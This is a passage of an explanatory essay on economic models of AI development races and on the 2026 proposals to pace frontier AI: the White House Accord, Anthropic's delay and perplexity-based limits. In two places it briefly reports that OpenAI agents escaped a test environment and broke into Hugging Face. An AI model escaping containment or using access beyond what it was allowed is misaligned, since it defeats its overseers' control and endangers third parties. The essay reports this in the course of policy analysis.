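A lab that chooses for itself has two further reasons to hurry. One is a commercial prize that only one lab can win, and labs that arrive earlier have better odds of winning it. The contest sensitivity, κ, sets how much a head start improves those odds. At the baseline value of 0.075, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a full year multiplies them by 2.5. Three labs that arrive together each have a one-third chance of winning, while a lab that arrives a year before two others has a 55% chance.

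The other reason is the hazard externality, the danger that a lab's speed creates for others and that the lab therefore ignores. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's business, but each lab cares only about losing its own.

With three labs, each lab that survives has a business worth *B*, and the winner also gets a prize worth 3*B*. Each lab can therefore expect 2*B*, its own business plus a third of the prize. A month's head start raises its chance of the prize by about 1.67 percentage points, which is worth 0.05*B*, or 2.5% of what it expects. Getting the money sooner adds 0.25%, so a month saved is worth 2.75%. But each lab carries a third of the industry's hazard, so one lab's extra month of delay removes only a third of *V*. The lab accepts the delay if *V*/3 is at least 2.75%, so *V* must be at least 8.25%.

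For *N* labs, the race settles at the speed where

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here π is the prize's share of everything the surviving labs stand to own, which is one half with three labs. The first term is the discount rate multiplied by the number of labs, because each lab counts only 1/*N* of the hazard. The second term is the reward for taking the prize from the other *N* − 1 labs. The right-hand side is the threshold a month of delay must meet to be worthwhile, and it rises with every new lab.

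| Labs | Hurdle (a month) | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One (derived) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Five | 12.5% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The row for one lab is derived here, since Gan solves this version of the race only for two or more. When *N* = 1, the contest term vanishes and the hurdle is *r*, as under the common rule, so a lone lab would act as a perfectly coordinated industry would. On these numbers, the second lab adds 47 percentage points, the third 22 and the fourth 6. The fifth adds nothing because four labs already put all their compute except the safety share into capability research.

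The whole 47-point increase comes from the labs' incentive to go faster, not from having a second set of dangerous systems. In Gan's main version, the labs share a fixed industry hazard, so two labs that both worked at the lone lab's pace would together be exactly as dangerous as the lone lab.

In the alternative version, where each lab brings its own hazard (a third of the original industry total), Gan reports that total risk rises with each added lab, up to five, in the cases calculated. The paper's formula and the points it gives along the curve imply a total risk of about 4% for one lab, between 51% and 60% for two, and 75% for three. If two labs both kept to the lone lab's pace, the total would be about 8%, so even in this version the second lab adds most of its risk by making both labs hurry. Beyond three labs, each lab does slightly less capability research, but total risk still rises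 because each added lab brings its own hazard.

### How much depends on the inputs

These percentages describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The model is set up to produce the 75% for three labs. Gan takes that figure and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and then chooses κ so that three competing labs will want to run at full speed. The model itself contributes the estimates of how the risk would change with fewer labs, more labs or a common rule. If the contest were half as sensitive to arrival dates, the three-lab figure would fall from 75% to 49%.

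Gan also tries a full-speed risk of 25%, the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. The risk with three racing labs is then 25%, against 3.8% under a common rule. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are lower still, at 5% to 10%. The table includes a 5% case. The figures for that case, and the two-lab figure for the 25% case, come from scaling down the baseline curve rather than from the paper.

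| Risk at full speed | One lab | Two labs | Three labs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 6% | 53% | 75% |
| 25% | 4% | about 15% | 25% |
| 5% | about 4% | about 6% | about 6% |

The lone lab's risk stays between 4% and 6% in every row because the lab slows down a great deal when the technology is very dangerous and only a little when it isn't. Competition removes that adjustment, so a rival adds a lot of risk if full-speed development is very dangerous and little if it is fairly safe. In the first two rows, the second lab more than doubles the lone lab's risk, as the strong claim requires. In the last row, it adds only about 2 percentage points, and the strong claim would hold there only if the second lab's own systems brought a separate hazard, which this version leaves out.

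The lone lab's patience is harder to believe than the rest. To reduce the risk to 6%, it would have to spend nearly six years on the takeoff and devote less than a thousandth of its compute to capability research. Investors might object well before then, as might a government worried about other countries. Gan calculates that if a common rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the risk would be 47%. A lone lab with the same limit would make the same choice, so its risk would also be 47%. Two racing labs take 28 months, already within the resulting 30-month limit, so their risk stays at 53%. The second lab then adds only 6 percentage points, and the strong claim fails by a wide margin.

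A higher discount rate makes less difference. If *r* were 9% a year instead of 3%, the lone lab's risk would double to about 12%, but two labs would also go faster, and the second would still add more than 40 percentage points. The added risk depends most on whether a lone lab could use the time that a rival takes away.

Gan lists several further limits. Each lab picks one research share for the whole period, so it can't move fast early and slow down near the dangerous end, or react when a rival pulls ahead. It ignores income from customers when making this choice. Compute keeps growing on schedule whatever the labs do, and safety research doesn't get faster as total compute grows. The labs also consider only their own stakes, so even the common rule isn't necessarily what the public would choose.

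### Which reason to hurry matters more

Labs may race mainly for the prize or mainly because they ignore the harm to others, and the two causes have different remedies. Gan removes each cause in turn from the three-lab race. If arriving early no longer helps a lab win the prize, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule. If the labs still compete for the prize but count all the hazard their own research adds, the risk falls to 33%, so the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap.

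The two causes multiply each other, so each one's share of the gap depends on which is counted first. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger will take more risk for any given prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap at the 75% risk level and 44% at the 25% level. The claim that labs race mainly to win therefore depends on believing the technology is very dangerous.

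Restraint by one lab does little about either cause. When one of three labs cuts its research share to 0.06%, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the same limit on all three labs would achieve. When the one lab cuts its share to 5% or 10% instead, the drop is also less than a third of what the same limit on all three would achieve.

A bigger safety budget helps more, but the labs respond by going faster. If all three must spend 25% of their compute on safety instead of 5%, they raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls to about 54%. Under a common rule with the same budget, the risk would be 4%. The model therefore predicts that rules that audit safety without limiting speed, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, would not slow the race.

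Open publication works better than either measure, at least in theory. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would increase a hazard that they all shared in full. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real publication falls short, because labs release findings late, keep some secret and can't stop foreign rivals from reading the rest. Still, the result implies that a second lab adds pressure because each lab can keep a lead to itself, not merely because there are two of them.

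### Splitting the same resources among more firms

In Gan's model, an extra lab brings its own compute. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn instead divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms, so each firm's share shrinks as the number of firms grows. Each firm splits its share between speed and safety, and puts a larger fraction into speed when there are more firms. The industry therefore moves faster on the same total resources.

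This most resembles a lab that splits in two, where the staff who leave take their skills to a competitor. Most real entrants fall in between, since they raise new money but hire from the same small group of researchers and buy chips from the same suppliers.

The extra resources that an entrant brings can raise or lower the risk of doom. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk reverses at a critical number of firms. Above that same number, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firms themselves. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each then has room to pursue safety as well as speed. Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

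Dziuda tells UChicago Harris that firms race even when AGI has a negative expected value for them, because "other firms are racing". A catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well race and hope to win.

Firms can prefer to keep racing even when all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI is worth 100 to the winner and that every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe. With two equally matched firms and a 20% risk of catastrophe, each can expect 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the race is worth running. With four equally matched firms and a 30% risk, each can expect 0.7 × 25 − 0.3 × 100 = −12.5, which is worse than the 0 each would get if nobody built AGI. But if one firm drops out and the risk falls only to 27%, that firm can expect −27, so it prefers to stay in.

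The example also shows why AI executives can be sincere in their warnings even as they keep building. A company can believe that the race is bad for everyone, including itself, and still be worse off if it leaves. For the same reason, it may ask the government for rules that bind its rivals too. Bueno de Mesquita points out that such requests need not be purely public-spirited, because common rules would ease the pressure on the company to sacrifice safety.

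*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter anyone, because the risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when a player compares deploying now with waiting. But the risk cancels out only if it is the same whether the player deploys or waits. That assumption makes sense for a firm that believes a rival will take the same risk a month later, but it does not hold in Gan's model, where a lab's own haste adds to the danger and a larger hazard gives it more reason to slow down.

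### Whether the third firm matters as much as the second

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), players decide how many restrictions to put on a technology. Fewer restrictions make it stronger, but past some unknown threshold it destroys everyone. The danger depends only on the least restricted version, so a second player who copies the first adds no separate risk. This result differs from the view of Dziuda, Polborn's co-author on other work, who says that more firms always make the race riskier.

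A lone developer in this model has nothing to gain from taking any risk, because it gets the prize anyway. With rivals, suppose that each player values the prize at a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost it. Polborn's formula then gives the risk in the safest equilibrium for two values of α, which measures how strongly the contest favours the more powerful technology. (It assumes that the danger rises in a straight line as the restrictions come off.)

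| Players | Risk when α = 3 | Risk when α = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 6.7% | 42% |
| Three | 6.1% | 39% |
| Five | 4.5% | 32% |

Polborn proves that two is the worst number of players when winning is worth no more to a player than avoiding a catastrophe. With more players, a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide who wins, while the catastrophe is just as bad for the player who causes it. In Gan's version with a fixed hazard per lab, the pressure from the contest peaks at three labs and then declines. The models therefore differ on the effect of later entrants, but in each, going from one developer to two makes things worse.

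In Polborn's model, the risk depends heavily on how reckless the second developer is, because the other players take as much risk as the most reckless one. Suppose α is 3 and the entrant values the prize half as much as avoiding a catastrophe, instead of a tenth as much. The risk with two players rises from 6.7% to 23%, even if the leader's values haven't changed. The leader matches the entrant because holding back would reduce its chance of winning without making a catastrophe less likely.

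These are also the best outcomes possible in the model. Everyone being totally reckless is always an equilibrium too, because a player who is careful alone loses strength without making anyone safer.

### Whether speed is dangerous at all

Losing time for safety work matters only if faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give reasons to doubt that it does. They distinguish state risk, which people face for as long as they live with a given level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing new technology. Gan makes the same distinction between state and step hazards.

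If all risk is state risk, meaning risk that builds up with time spent at a dangerous stage of technology, moving faster is safer. If the stage carries a 1% risk per year, a society that passes through it in 10 years faces about half the risk of one that takes 20. Stopping there would be the worst choice, because a catastrophe would eventually be certain. If no safer stage followed, the chance of long-term survival would be zero at any speed.

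The effect of speed on transition risk is less clear-cut. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model yearly risk as proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the total risk over a given amount of progress by 2^(ζ − 1). At ζ = 1, speed makes no difference, as in a fixed series of experiments that each carry the same risk whenever they take place. At ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk, perhaps because simultaneous experiments make each other more dangerous. If ζ is below 1, faster progress reduces the risk.

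Gan's state hazard corresponds to ζ = 0 and the step hazard to ζ = 1, so a lab has no reason to slow down under either. The case for delay depends entirely on safety knowledge that builds up with time. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, *V* would be negative at every speed, and the labs would not slow down either while racing or under a common rule. In that case, a second lab that made the first one hurry would reduce the danger.

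Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this possibility. In one of their examples, technology makes the world more dangerous while safety measures improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on the pace of technology. Humanity has a chance of surviving forever if technology grows slowly enough, but a catastrophe becomes certain if it grows faster than the safety measures can offset. They present this as a limit on their main result, which applies only when every technology that affects risk speeds up together. An AI company that speeds up its rival's capability research without speeding up safety research to match is much closer to this example than to the main result.

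How much a month of safety research lowers the risk is therefore a central question, and nobody has measured it. Gan sets the value so that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff cuts the risk from 75% to 40%. The AI Futures Project had judged that a system of outside risk assessments and government limits would lower the risk by that much, and Gan assumes that a pause would do the same. Gan also keeps the value constant, which assumes that safety researchers learn as much in a month with the first model as with the last. If they can learn the important lessons only from the most capable systems, a delay early in the takeoff lowers the risk less than the model implies, and a delay near the end lowers it more.

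Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue for speed on the grounds that people will pay more for safety as growth makes them richer. Risk may therefore rise at first and then fall. In one calculation, humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. If policymakers respond optimally, speed can be beneficial even when ζ is somewhat above 1, because faster progress gives them more reason to take precautions.

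But that response comes from a single planner who weighs the danger to everyone, whereas each racing lab ignores the danger to the others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. They also cite Shulman and Thornley, who argued in 2024 that governments do far less about existential risk than even a conventional discount rate would justify.

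In the 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth*, the safest growth rate is typically positive and may be high. The paper adds, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that this rate can be finite if risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Even then, the paper argues against stagnation but doesn't settle whether a particular race is too fast.

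Delay also leaves humanity exposed for longer to dangers that have nothing to do with AI, and that AI might help to prevent. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that a one-year delay of superintelligence would reduce AI risk by about 1% and increase natural existential risk, from events such as asteroid impacts, by only 0.0001%. It uses an estimate of existential risk from nuclear war of about 1 in 1,000 per century, or roughly 0.001% for an extra year. The 1% is a judgement, but it could be many times too high and still outweigh these other risks. Longer exposure to advanced AI systems already in use could count more seriously against delay. In Gan's baseline, this exposure cancels about a quarter of the benefit of an extra month. It cancels more than half if the full-speed takeoff lasts 9 months instead of 18 but carries the same total danger.

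## When rivals hold back and when they race

In Gan's model, each lab picks one pace at the start and keeps to it, so no lab can slow down on condition that the others do the same. Real companies watch each other and adjust. Fudenberg and Koh ask when watching and adjusting is enough for two profit-seeking firms to develop AI at a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

### Two firms that can see each other

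At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Neither firm faces any danger while both are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, both face a hazard that may grow with that firm's distance above the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A pause doesn't remove the hazard until the threshold has caught up, because the systems that are too capable still exist.

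Before any disaster, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate, β. A firm earns more when it is ahead than when it is behind, but unlike most earlier models, this one has no finish line and no prize for reaching it first.

Fudenberg and Koh focus on two strategies. A firm using the racing strategy goes at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level with each other race up to the safety threshold and then advance exactly as fast as the threshold does. If they are slightly above it, both pause until the threshold catches up. A firm that has fallen behind goes at full speed until it draws level, while the firm in front chooses when to stop and wait for it.

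The rule that a firm races when it is behind deters cheating. If two firms are level and one starts to race, the other follows at once, so the cheat faces the danger of a race and gains almost no lead.

An invented example shows when each strategy can last. Suppose that the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, and that a year at full speed raises a firm's own profits by about 10% (α = 0.10) and lowers its rival's by about 4% (β = 0.04). Safety advances at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5), so each year a racing firm gains half a year more capability than a pacing firm. That extra half-year adds about 5% to annual profit growth if one firm gains it alone, but only about 3% if both do. In general, the two figures are (1 − *g*)α and (1 − *g*)(α − β), and they are the points at which the firms' behaviour changes:

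| Hazard above the threshold | Two firms | A lone firm (derived) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 3% a year | Race | Races |
| 3% to 5% a year | Race or pace | Races |
| Over 5% a year | Pace | Paces |

In the top row, the firms gain more when both race than when both hold back, so they would abandon a pact to hold back. In the bottom row, a firm with a lead would slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

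In the middle row, pacing and racing are both equilibria. With a hazard of 4% and a discount rate of 12%, two pacing firms can each expect the equivalent of 11.1 years of current profits, and two racing firms 10 years. Both firms would therefore rather pace, but a firm can't get that outcome by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the leader faces a rival that will never slow down. If the leader tries slowing down, it ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start, so it keeps racing.

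### What a lone firm would do

The last column of the table covers a firm with no rival. Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss this case, but they solve a problem with a single decision-maker in their proofs, and the column applies that solution. With no rival to reduce its profits, the firm gains the full 5% from racing, so it races at any hazard below 5%.

At a 4% annual hazard, a lone firm runs a 33% risk of disaster over ten years. Two firms run the same risk if they race, because the hazard depends only on the more capable firm, and no risk if they both hold back. Contrary to the strong claim, a second developer here either leaves the risk unchanged or removes it. Rivalry makes a joint advance less profitable for each firm, so each gives up less by holding back.

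This result depends heavily on what a lone firm earns. A company that already has every customer might gain less than 10% from another year of progress, and it would then start pacing at a lower hazard. The model also leaves out the possibility of a separate accident at the entrant, and it has no winner-takes-all prize, which caused most of the harm in Gan's high-risk case. The result is better evidence that a second developer need not start a race than that a second developer would make AI safer.

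Pacing also has to begin early. At a 4% hazard, two firms that are level with each other and already above the threshold will pause if safety would take less than about 19 months to catch up. If it would take longer, they race, because during a long pause they would lose growth and still be exposed to the hazard.

### Safety gains that encourage racing

Better safety research can lead the firms either to race or to hold back. If it raises *g* from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs drop to 1.2% and 2%, and racing is no longer an equilibrium at a 4% hazard. The firms give up less by holding back when safety advances almost as fast as they can.

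But suppose a new safeguard leaves *g* unchanged and halves the hazard above the threshold, from 4% to 2%. The hazard is now below the lower cutoff of 3%, so racing becomes worthwhile for two firms that were pacing at no risk. The safeguard therefore makes disaster more likely, because the firms start to race and run an 18% risk over the next ten years.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) links safety and progress differently. According to a summary in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), investments in the two are complements in that model, so more of one makes the other more worthwhile. A developer that learns to build safer systems may then build more powerful ones and lose part of the safety it gained. Gan's labs did much the same when they went faster in response to a larger safety budget.

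### What rivals know about each other

In the analysis so far, each firm immediately sees how fast the other is moving. But AI companies develop and use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, and let each firm see only what its rival has deployed.

A firm can now cheat throughout the lag before its rival responds, and it keeps the lead it built. In the invented example, pacing at a 4% hazard can last with any lag up to about seven years. At 3.2%, just above the lower cutoff, the limit is only about 14 months. These limits are long because profits grow slowly in the example. If growth, hazard and discount rate were all ten times as high, the limits would be about nine months and six weeks.

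Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. But with a lag, racing is also a Nash equilibrium at every level of hazard, including levels at which a lone firm would pace. If an equally advanced rival will race regardless, a firm that stops alone doesn't slow the frontier or reduce the danger. A second developer can therefore create a danger that was absent before, if each firm expects the other to race. Nash equilibrium is a weaker test than the one behind the table, because it doesn't require a firm's planned responses to make sense in situations that never arise.

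Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators follow their internal research. They also assume that a hidden model is harmless until its developer deploys it. That assumption looks optimistic, because in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Armstrong and colleagues are less favourable to openness, because some of the races they model are more dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities. Emery and colleagues trace this kind of result to the extreme assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its margin. They replace that assumption with a measure of decisiveness, which sets how much a small advantage improves a team's odds.

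Teams compete less when they discover they are far apart and cut more corners when they discover they are close. In a very decisive race, the extra corner-cutting outweighs the reduced competition, so secrecy is safer. This reverses as luck starts to matter more, and openness is usually safer. Under most settings, more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones, whatever the teams know.

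Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. They find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, because the likely loser is a weaker team that has cut more corners, and because each team relies on the other for some of the safety.

A wide gap between rivals can be more dangerous than a narrow one. In the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a wider gap lowers the risk when the rivals have little enmity and raises it when they have a lot. A plausible reason is that a follower that is far behind and desperate not to lose can win only by gambling. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a larger lead never makes the leader more willing to wait, and can make it less willing, because waiting means giving up that lead.

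### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can also cause harm even when they are not trying to win. In 2016, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several well-meaning parties can each take a step that affects everyone. The step happens if any one of them decides in favour, so the most optimistic party decides the outcome for all.

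Suppose a training run is unsafe, and each developer capable of it has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If *n* developers judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10% for one developer, 19% for two and 41% for five. The risk rises with the number of developers even if none of them is greedy, hurried or careless, and even if they aren't competing.

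As with independent accidents, the second developer adds slightly less risk than the first. The curse therefore makes the strong claim true only if the second developer is a worse judge than the first, or if one developer's decision to proceed leads the other to follow against its better judgement.

Developers who share evidence tend to make the same mistakes, so a second developer adds less risk, as it does when accidents share a cause. If each developer has a 10% chance of misjudging, the chance that at least one does is 14.5% when their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, compared with 19% when they are independent. Sharing evidence can also improve each developer's judgement, which lowers the 10%.

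Deference reduces the risk more, because developers check each other's judgment. If two developers agree to proceed only when both think the step is safe, the chance that they wrongly proceed is 1%, compared with 10% for a lone developer. Five developers who follow the majority wrongly proceed less than 1% of the time. But a veto also blocks safe steps. If each of five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe step dangerous, a rule of unanimity stops it 41% of the time.

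A developer can also hold back without an agreement, by treating a rival's restraint as evidence that a step is unsafe. Suppose that a step is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and that every developer judges correctly 90% of the time. A developer that concludes the step is safe should be 90% confident. If it then learns that a rival has independently judged the step unsafe, its confidence should fall to 50%. But it has to know why the rival stopped. A company that sees another delay a training run can't easily tell whether the reason is a safety concern or a shortage of chips.

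### The call for pacing and the replies

In the summer of 2026, the leading American companies began to say publicly why they were slowing down. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to deploy and put its largest planned training run on hold. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Axios's *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes executives who felt unable to slow the race safely on their own and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint.

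Six days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for a slowdown. AI was now speeding up its own development, and a more capable version of the Hugging Face swarm could do catastrophic damage. The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its practices and report incidents.
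2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to improve alignment.

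Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised the same access for evaluators. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, backed a slower pace too. Amodei had asked for antitrust waivers because competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing on how fast they develop products. Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption or new laws to begin.

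Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In the model with a lag, hiding capabilities while research continues is close to the worst form of restraint. Each company would know less about what its rivals had built, so each would have more to gain by cheating and more reason to suspect the others of cheating.

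The agreement among executives doesn't show that their firms were in a position where pacing could last. Firms in the middle row of the table would sincerely call for mutual restraint but might keep racing. A leader may also have a selfish motive for proposing restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed to slow it. A common speed limit would tend to preserve such a lead. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader instead waits and lets its rival catch up, so it gives up more to show good faith.

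Governments were less receptive. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese side dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already told Axios readers that he thought America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. This reasoning sustains the racing equilibrium. It may be right, but two governments could each believe that the other won't pause, and each be right only because the other believes it too.

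### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of control:

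- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the Accord has no penalties or means of enforcement and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't prescribe one method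 of testing.

The controls could lower each company's own risk if the companies carry them out well, but they do less to reduce induced risk. The Accord sets no limit on speed, and each company's auditors report to a committee of its own board. Pacing can hold only if rivals find out quickly when a company speeds up. Outside evaluators could tell them, but only if the companies let the evaluators publish what they learn about internal progress. The regular meetings are the part of the Accord most likely to affect the race, because companies could use them to agree on a common limit.

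### A number to share

Any such limit needs a measure that every company can apply. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki gives the company's results for perplexity, a measure that AI companies usually keep secret. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, the small unit of text that language models work with. A model that narrows the next token down to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10, so lower is better. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, measured on a fixed sample of its own code after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

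| Model | Log-perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| The model that began to produce major mathematical results | about 0.76 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to pass a first limit, based on perplexity and other measures, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to the current practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Developers would then set the next limit in the same way. This resembles the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model, except that the threshold would rise when researchers reached a milestone rather than simply with time.

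Perplexity is a poor measure of capability because it misses everything that companies add after pretraining, including the training that teaches models to reason at length. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's figures barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. A cap on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Companies also train and test on different data, so one company's 0.76 may not be comparable to another's.

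Publication also gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", as OpenAI acknowledges. Models differ on whether that is dangerous. In the decisive races modelled by Emery and colleagues, companies that learn they are nearly level cut more corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the same knowledge lets each company respond to the other, which makes pacing easier to sustain. Which result applies depends on whether companies can still react after seeing the figures. Pretraining runs follow one another over months and years, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's result, unless one company expects its next run to settle the contest.

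Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, soon supported the initiative and reported that the company's own base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's dataset, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026). This one reply shows that companies can measure different models on the same data if they want to.

### Six weeks of restraint

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had sent a more expensive signal by postponing pretraining of its next model from November to January. The company delayed the work by at least six weeks to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and improve its alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposes a law based on risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successor, and capability limits tied to safety.

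The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could use a much more capable new model for safety work but not to develop the next generation. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Its smaller research projects continue, so the delay is not a full pause.

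Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a field where the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival were three months behind, the delay would cut the lead by about half. The same article notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

Google's releases aren't yet evidence that restraint has failed, because a follower goes at full speed under both of Fudenberg and Koh's strategies, which differ only once it catches up with the leader. If Google or OpenAI then slowed down too, Anthropic's delay would look like the start of pacing. If they kept going, Anthropic would have given up part of its lead for a short period of lower risk, and restraint by only one lab achieves little in Gan's model.

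Anthropic hasn't promised to wait for that answer. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* says that Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and that he considers self-regulation inadequate because one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. This is the same problem as the unilateralist's curse, and a binding law would address it by taking the decision away from the most optimistic developer. Some critics want to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Others fear that the largest companies would write the rules to keep smaller ones out.

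At the start of December 2026, these were still proposals. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that OpenAI's essay announced no agreement between companies, and the measures in Amodei's second essay are Anthropic's alone. Between governments, the clearest step was a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that America is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, and that it can hold China back in other ways, such as chip controls.

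An agreement among the Accord's signatories would also leave out some capable companies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. By OpenAI's own measure, Microsoft's base model is already well past GPT-4.

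## Whether another developer would have entered anyway

Because companies such as Microsoft are so close behind, any frontier developer can argue that its absence would change little, since another developer would take its place. The strength of this replacement argument depends on *r*, the probability that an identical replacement would have entered.

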